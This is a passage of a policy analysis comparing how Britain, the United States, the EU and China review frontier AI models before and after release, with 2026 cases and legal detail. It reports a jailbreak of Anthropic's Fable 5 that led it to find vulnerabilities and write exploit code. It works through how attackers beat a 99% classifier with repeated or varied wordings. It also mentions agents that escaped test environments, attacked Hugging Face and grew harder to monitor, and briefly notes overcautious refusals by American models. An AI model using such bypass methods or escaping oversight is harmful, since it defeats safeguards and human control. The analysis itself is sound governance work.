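Others argue, plausibly, that working more closely with the White House could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The centre had tested at least one of the models at issue in the government's mid-2026 export and release decisions, but its work seems to have had little effect on them, according to Transformer. An independent centre without influence wouldn't protect the public very well either. But more money and better access to the president wouldn't answer the critics if the centre still couldn't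 publish an unfavourable result about an American model.

### When Washington closed the door

AISI has more money and publishes more, but nearly all the models it most wants to test belong to American companies. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. In a letter that month, AISI cited Anthropic as saying that no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model.

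British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit, which carried Bloomberg's report, describes this as a reversal of the American policy. According to The Telegraph, Narayan had lobbied for the change. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

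Voluntary access has advantages. AISI could start work without waiting for a new law, and developers have let it test models with the safeguards off, which they might resist if they thought a regulator would use the results against them. METR likewise supports trying out evaluation methods without the extra friction of formal oversight. The flaws found in ChatGPT Agent show that testers can find serious problems under these arrangements.

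But testers can lose access for reasons unrelated to the quality of their testing. The developer can refuse it, offer too few days or release a new version before the testers have finished. In September a foreign government intervened, even though AISI had agreements with the companies. A British law requiring developers to submit their models wouldn't fully solve this, because the US government could still forbid the companies to comply. Britain could ban them from selling an untested model, but it would then have to decide whether British companies and public services should go without it.

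## Deciding on release in the United States

In the United States, the developer normally decides when to release a model. President Trump's order on frontier models, signed on 2 June 2026, states that it doesn't create a licensing system. Ten days later, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models it had released that week.

### Four forms of decision

A government can influence a release in four main ways. Suppose that, in the invented cyber case, a government institute finds that the model completes 18% of hard tasks, above the developer's limit of 10%.

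- If the government can only give advice, the institute tells the developer, which can release the model anyway.
- Under a waiting period, the developer has to hold the model back for a fixed time, such as 30 days. The government can use the time to warn power companies, but afterwards the developer can go ahead.
- Under a licence, the developer can't release the model until an official agrees.
- If the government can order a withdrawal, the developer needs no permission to release the model but may later have to stop selling it.

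The choice between a licensing law and the other arrangements matters most when the government does nothing. If the agency had too few staff, a licensing law would hold up every model, while the other arrangements would let models go on sale unexamined. An order to withdraw a model also comes late, when customers already rely on it and attackers may have used it. The order will achieve little if anyone could download the weights.

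A law can combine these forms. For example, companies planning a large merger in the United States usually have to notify the government and wait 30 days. If officials object, they have to ask a court to stop the merger.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

Most of the order concerns the defence of government and private computer systems. Its section on frontier models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, including a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models exceed the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and others. The government shares its assessments with developers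 and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer may not know how close its model is to the threshold.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model still under development would be covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. One aim is to protect critical infrastructure, so a partner might be a power company that uses the model to find weaknesses in its own network before attackers have a similar model.

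Under the order, the government's access can start up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to partners, who get it before the public does. Summaries such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describe this as access for up to 30 days before release, which sounds like public release. If a developer plans to give its model to power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government's access could start on 30 January. Because 30 days is a maximum, two days of access would also fit the text. The order doesn't say what happens if the government finds a serious problem on the last day. It therefore provides for government advice, and for a waiting period if the developer chooses to accept one.

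The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The order also doesn't mention how a developer uses a model internally before release, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were mostly copies of an internal research model.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create such a requirement lawfully. The disclaimer covers only this section, however. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them. The order also creates no rights enforceable against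 the government, so a developer could not sue merely because officials had departed from it.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework had been ready on time but declined to describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that White House staff went through the framework with a larger group of companies on 4 August, and that those companies agreed to it. Companies that were not invited did not learn what it contained.

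Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters after that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

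The government also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Late testing makes the government more likely to test the version customers will get. But it leaves the developer less time to fix a serious flaw, and the government learns little about what earlier versions did inside the company.

The framework excludes open models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. This is a large gap, because a government can't recall an open model once it is released. If review before release is worthwhile, it is probably most valuable for open models.

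The order required secrecy for the cyber benchmark and the threshold, but it didn't classify the framework. The White House official told Axios that this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework, while accepting that there may be good reasons to withhold some parts (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check which models it covered, who had a copy, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that also arose in the dispute over British access.

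### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had given the US government a chance to look at Fable 5 before its release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

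At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department. The department uses these letters to require one company to get a licence for exports that it could otherwise make freely. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The department threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

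Anthropic says the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Mayer Brown, drawing on press reports, says a US company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and reach the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attack code. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a much narrower finding, in which Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit one.

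Anthropic then gave other models the same problems. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, an attacker without access to Fable 5 could have used other models to do everything the report described. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the results show only that the examples in the report were easy. Amazon's method might also have worked on harder examples.

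Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the department's AI centre, then called CAISI. He also confirmed that no other department had done a review and said none was required. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that administration officials have given another reason for the decision, which is that Anthropic didn't respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

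On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. Organisations on an approved list could use Mythos 5 again, and so could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards now existed, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick said in a public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

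### The retest and the conditions

Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the developer's summary of a government finding, and it omits details readers need to judge it, such as how long the researchers had and what they tried. The finding also gives little reason for having withdrawn the model if the old safeguards were already that strong. If they weren't strong enough, readers need to know what the new classifier changed besides blocking one known technique.

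Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, said that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" and to work with the government, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic lists four commitments of its own:

- early government access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers
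- rapid notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and a chance for the government to test the new safeguards
- staff and computing for joint research
- work towards a shared voluntary standard for testing and security across the industry

Some of these continue work Anthropic was already doing. The company presents them as commitments rather than licence terms, and its announcement doesn't say whether breaking one would bring the controls back.

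Lutnick's public statement identifies the approved products only by name, whereas an aircraft licence would identify the exact design. The part of Fable 5 that had changed since 12 June was its classifier, which Anthropic said it would keep adjusting over the following weeks to reduce false alarms. The government may have had a private record of the version it tested. Without one, it could not later tell whether customers still had the safeguards it had examined.

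### Blocking 99% of attempts

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but attackers can try more than once. If the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9%, that chance would drop to about 10%, so the exact rate matters.

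Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier tends to treat similar requests in similar ways. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a request, and the classifier always blocks 990 of them and never blocks the other ten, for a block rate of 99%. An attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while one who tries 100 different wordings has about a 65% chance. If someone finds one of the ten and posts it online, every reader can use it to get through every time.

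Attackers also improve their chances over time by learning from refusals. But the developer can notice a hundred suspicious requests from one account and close that account. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for this reason. A useful test would therefore measure how long a skilled person needs to get past the safeguards while the monitoring is running, as AISI does when it reports the hours its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak.

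Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, when an attacker gets past the classifier, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to be useful. The figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report and doesn't show how the classifier would handle a different one.

### An export rule used as a recall

The Commerce Department relied on two legal powers. One lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the department had some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do, but calls a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person unprecedented.

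Two other steps were new. The department treated the model itself as a controlled item, when earlier rules had concerned weights or source code. It also treated use over the internet as an export, although three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had led industry to believe it wasn't one. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters don't think the department has that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing among other things that the directive went beyond the law.

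Export law is an awkward way to deal with a jailbreak. The directive's terms barred foreigners from using Fable 5 regardless of the risk they posed, but let any American keep using it, including criminals. Anthropic recalled the model for everyone only because it couldn't tell which users were American. A developer that already checked its customers' nationality could have complied by blocking only foreigners, which would have left Americans able to exploit the flaw.

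### Whether this amounts to licensing

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to make the model generally available but gave it only to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July, the administration had reportedly cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, uses these events as its main evidence. It argues that the government now sets the standard, influences who gets a model early and decides when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to the request, but it may have felt pressure to do so because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

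Others in politics make the same argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto system of involuntary licensing, which its author had predicted when Trump signed the order. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" that affects companies case by case without clear rules. Critics could also cite Kessler's statement to the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's pathway.

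The administration holds that the framework is voluntary and that section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing. It regards the June directive as a separate response to a particular risk under an existing export law. Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases but told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". In September the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The White House Accord, signed the same day, is also voluntary.

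The administration is largely right about the law. Anthropic released Fable 5 without a licence, and nothing in the order would have stopped OpenAI from doing the same with GPT-5.6. But the critics have the better case about what a leading developer can safely do. A company that ignores the government's request to delay a release may lose the product three days after launch, so such a request is hard to refuse.

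This arrangement also lacks some of the advantages of a real licence. A licensing law would normally set out what a company had to prove, when it could expect an answer and how it could appeal. It would also assure the public that somebody had examined every model above the threshold. Under the current system, a developer that stays out of the framework could release a model without government review if it was willing to risk a letter afterwards.

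### What a federal law would have to settle

In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office, five senators asked the administration in August to work with Congress on a statute. They accepted that the government may have had real security concerns in June, but argued that even a justified intervention does harm if nobody can predict the next one. Their questions included how an affected company could present technical evidence and appeal, and whether independent experts could take part in the cyber benchmark.

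Federal proposals include the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, the American AI Security Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. The Center for American Progress calls the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to address the problem. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

Five details determine how much power any such law would give the government. The table compares the two procedures used in 2026 and the think tank's proposal on each of them.

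| | Executive Order 14409 | June export directive | Center for American Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The NSA director designates the model; the developer decides on release | The commerce secretary | The executive, subject to the courts and perhaps Congress |
| Trigger | A classified cyber threshold | An unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Left to Congress |
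| Time limit | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None announced; lifted after 18 days | Temporary, with the length left to Congress |
| If the government is late | Nothing in the order stops the release | The restriction stays in force | Left to Congress |
| Outside evaluators | No stated role | No formal role, though Amazon's researchers reported the flaw | No stated role |

The framework reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology would let a developer go ahead if the government misses a deadline. This protects companies from an agency that never answers, but it also gives them a reason to supply records slowly until the deadline passes. A law could address that by pausing the deadline while the agency waits for information from the developer. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal instead, an official could block a model without giving a reason that a court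 could examine.

The trigger is also difficult to define because the order's benchmark measures what a model can do, whereas the dispute over Fable 5 was about its safeguards. Two models could have the same cyber score but present very different risks because one is much easier to jailbreak. A law that used only a capability threshold would help the government identify which models to examine, but not decide which ones to stop.

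A scale for the severity of jailbreaks could help, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. A method that worked on the first try for many kinds of attack would score much higher. The companies proposing the scale would often score their own products, so a regulator would need someone else to check the scores.

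The Super Intelligence Force may also propose changes in its report to the president. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter covers standards for advanced models and whether companies should have to notify the government of hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Mandatory notification would give officials better information but no power to refuse a release.

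### The arguments over mandatory approval

The simplest argument for mandatory approval is that a voluntary system fails with the developer that most needs checking. Representative Ami Bera, who praised Anthropic's cooperation, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler cited the export controls, which are a real deterrent for an American company with foreign customers. But the government has to know about a danger before it can write a letter, and a company may prevent the government from finding out by avoiding testing.

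Supporters also argue that a law would treat companies more equally. At the same hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. A large developer may like such a process partly because it can afford the lawyers and test staff, which a smaller rival might struggle to pay for. Congress could reduce that problem by applying the law only to the most capable models, although the threshold would have to change as models improve. Congress could also set clear rules without requiring a licence for every model. A published power to order withdrawals, with a right of appeal, would address many of the complaints about what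 happened in June.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that although the order rejects "an FDA for AI", it also creates a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities, which any workable approval system would need. The benchmark is a useful start, but it covers only cyber capabilities, and outsiders can't check it because it is classified.

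The most serious objection is that officials could abuse the power to approve releases. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including limits on what a model may say. The Center for American Progress worries that, under the present arrangement, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. Neither group offers evidence that this has happened. The usual answer is that a statute with published criteria, written reasons and court review would limit officials more than an unwritten system does. But courts tend to defer to the government on national security, and a company that needs approval for its next model may prefer not to sue over the current one.

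Opponents could also argue on free speech grounds that requiring permission to release a model is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with suspicion because it stops speech before anyone has heard it. An approval law might still survive if it dealt with dangerous capabilities rather than opinions, set short deadlines and allowed quick access to a court. An agency that tried to build the same system from an old statute would be in a weaker position, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great economic and political importance.

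Another objection is that delay helps foreign competitors. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that the limits on American models threatened to slow innovation and help Chinese developers. The five senators report that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. They also note that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July attack because refusals by American models hindered the work. The rise in share price doesn't show that customers switched. The refusals came from developers' safeguards rather than from a licensing decision, though the senators suspect that companies were overcorrecting under government pressure. The senators conclude that the harm comes from unpredictability. Customers can plan for a 30-day review much more easily than for the sudden withdrawal of a model.

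Customers might also take government approval as proof of safety, even though regulators would have to rely on the same weak evidence as everyone else: small samples, incomplete logs and tests of models that may suspect they are being tested. Anthropic adds that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so a regulator that demanded perfection would halt all new releases. But the developer already has to decide using the same evidence, and it profits from releasing the model. A regulator could instead grant limited approval, for example by letting 50 power companies use the model for three months before anyone else can buy it. This would give the regulator some evidence from real use, but probably not much about attackers, since they would not be among the 50 companies.

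## Deciding on release in the European Union and China

In the European Union, a developer can release a frontier model without anyone's permission, but a regulator can later restrict it or take it off the market. In China, a company must pass a government review before it offers a chatbot to the public. In 2026, the US government did some pre-release review and some post-release restriction, without a law written for either.

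### What a developer owes the EU before release

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers.

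Article 55 of the Act gives them four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and document the results
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack

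The risks include cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The safety evaluations in earlier sections cover similar risks. But the developer in the hypothetical cyber case would still decide for itself whether a model that completes 10% of hard tasks is safe enough to sell.

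### The code of practice

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign.

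Under that chapter, a developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office. It describes the model and its evaluations, explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and states what conditions would make that risk unacceptable. The report is close to a safety case and would answer several of the questions an outsider should ask about the invented model. The AI Office should have it by the time the model goes on sale. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. Customers could then use the model for three weeks before the regulator reads the full argument for releasing it.

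The code also asks for evaluations by qualified, independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with an earlier model accepted as a safe reference. The developer must have good reason to think that the new model's risk is no higher, based on evidence such as benchmark scores and known design differences. This exception saves scarce evaluators for the models that most need them, but the developer makes the comparison, and a benchmark run with weak elicitation could make a more dangerous model look as safe as the reference.

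The other exception applies when the developer looks early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still release the model.

How often developers can use this second exception depends on who counts as qualified. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their skills and independence, and discussed it with experts from 19 organisations in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would have to be expert in the risk they assess and free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Strict scoring would keep out weak evaluators, but it could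 also leave so few qualified ones that more developers could truthfully report finding none.

EU officials say the Act itself requires external testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said so in November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, and the code sets out the detailed duty. Meta could argue that thorough internal testing meets the same legal requirement, and no court has ruled on this yet.

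### Powers after release

The Commission's powers are in Articles 91 to 93. They form a rough sequence, although it doesn't have to use every step.

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can begin by requesting the developer's test records and any other information it needs to check compliance.

If the answers aren't enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets it appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which go much further than any of the voluntary agreements described earlier. The Commission can demand the weights, the source code, access to the computers that host the model, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off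 logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. A developer that refused the Commission access could be fined, whereas OpenAI decides which employees Apollo Research may question and which models it may study.

When the Commission chooses an expert, the same regulation requires it to consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts the expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. This may be awkward because the people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked under contract with the companies that make them. The developer can object to an expert but can't choose a replacement.

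As a last step, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a developer reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

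The Commission also has an emergency power that comes close to a hold point. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. If the AI Office learned a week before launch that the invented model actually completes 18% of the hard tasks, and that the developer had hidden the runs showing this, it could probably block the launch. It would have a weaker case against a developer that had reported the 18% and argued that the risk was acceptable.

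### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some questions concerned copyright and training data, while others, sent to developers of the most advanced models, concerned safety. The safety questions covered what access outside evaluators had been given and what the developer did about their recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

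Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the requests as legally binding for general-purpose models, and the Act allows fines for not complying. The letters are titled "Simple request for information", which is a kind of request that companies can ignore for some other types of AI system.

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, this time about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, what happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies have changed. According to Uuk (2026),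 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. That reply suggests the AI Office had not yet used Article 92 to evaluate either company's models, and the office had announced no such evaluation of any other company's models.

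ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has also tested models. It received access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September after months of negotiation over the type and scope of that access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra sooner, about a week after launch, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5 et GPT‑6*. Customers could already use that model when the agency tested it, and ENISA depended on the developers' cooperation, much as Britain's AISI does.

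A formal case would raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing, which lawyers dispute, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal model that OpenAI had never sold. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the Commission gains power over an internal model only after it has done damage. The Commission could also rely on Article 55, which requires developers of models already on the market to deal with risks from development.

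Limits on staff and budget may constrain enforcement more than the law does. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*, the AI Office had over 140 staff before the new powers took effect, more than 40 of them in its safety unit. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent scientists supports them. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the non-profit Pour Demain that called the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

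Pour Demain and other groups have also written to EU leaders, asking them to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that developers still decide what counts as "safe" and when they have tested enough, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. More access wouldn't fully solve this, since an official with the weights and all the logs would still need a standard to judge them by.

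The office is considering longer inspections. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, with questions about who should grade the evaluators, how to settle disputes over scope and how long a developer may delay publication. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

### China's review before launch

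China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot, needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

The company assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. It then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with documents such as its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the national regulator, which publishes the names of the services it accepts. By the end of 2024, it had accepted 302 services. A company that builds an app on somebody else's accepted model can usually go through a simpler local registration.

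A company can't lawfully launch until it has completed "filing", so the process works much like a licence. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were questioning the models themselves as well as reviewing the paperwork, and that one company had failed its first attempt without getting a clear explanation.

The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies use it to prepare their filings. It sets these minimum samples and pass marks:

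| What the assessor checks | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the listed risks | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
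| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. It includes ordinary questions about China's political system, history and culture.

These numbers are far more definite than anything in the EU code, with the advantage that a company knows the target before it starts. But a 90% pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and it applies to the average across all questions. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each other risk. In a bank of 2,000, a model could give unacceptable answers to every question on a risk with only 20 questions and lose about one percentage point. The company also writes the question bank, so it could choose easy questions, although officials who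 ask their own questions might notice.

### How far the Chinese tests cover severe risks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The first group includes political content, such as subversion and damage to the country's image, but also terrorism and violence.

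Some dangerous requests could fall under these headings. If a tester asks how to build a bomb, a model passes by refusing. But the test measures the model's replies to questions, and the standard doesn't test whether the model could break into a power company's network if someone got past its safeguards. A model's performance in AISI's simulated attack on a company network would not affect its score on the Chinese question bank.

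Chinese officials know about these risks. The standard's predecessor, a 2024 technical document, advised companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test or pass mark for these risks. A national framework on AI safety from September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control at greater length, but it is guidance that companies don't have to satisfy before launch. The regulator may ask about such dangers privately during a review, but the published pass marks don't require it to.

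### Permission before release or powers after it

If the regulator does nothing, a service stays off the public market in China but goes on sale in the EU. The EU approach delays developers less and can use evidence from real customers, which METR found helpful when it reviewed Claude Opus 4.6. China's approach is safer for irreversible harms, provided reviewers check for them.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical cyber model wanted to release it in both China and the EU today. Chinese officials could keep the model off the market because of its answers about politics, or approve it without learning how many of the 200 cyber tasks it completes. In the EU, the Model Report should include that number and the reasons for accepting it, but the developer could start selling the model before anyone at the AI Office had checked either. Neither review would normally stop the developer from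 using the model internally in the meantime, because China's rules cover public services and the EU's depend largely on whether a model is placed on the market.

A system that covered what the EU's rules cover, and applied when China's do, would be close to a licence for frontier models. It would need a pass mark for dangerous capabilities, which is much harder to justify than one for unacceptable answers, because an official can judge an answer by reading it.

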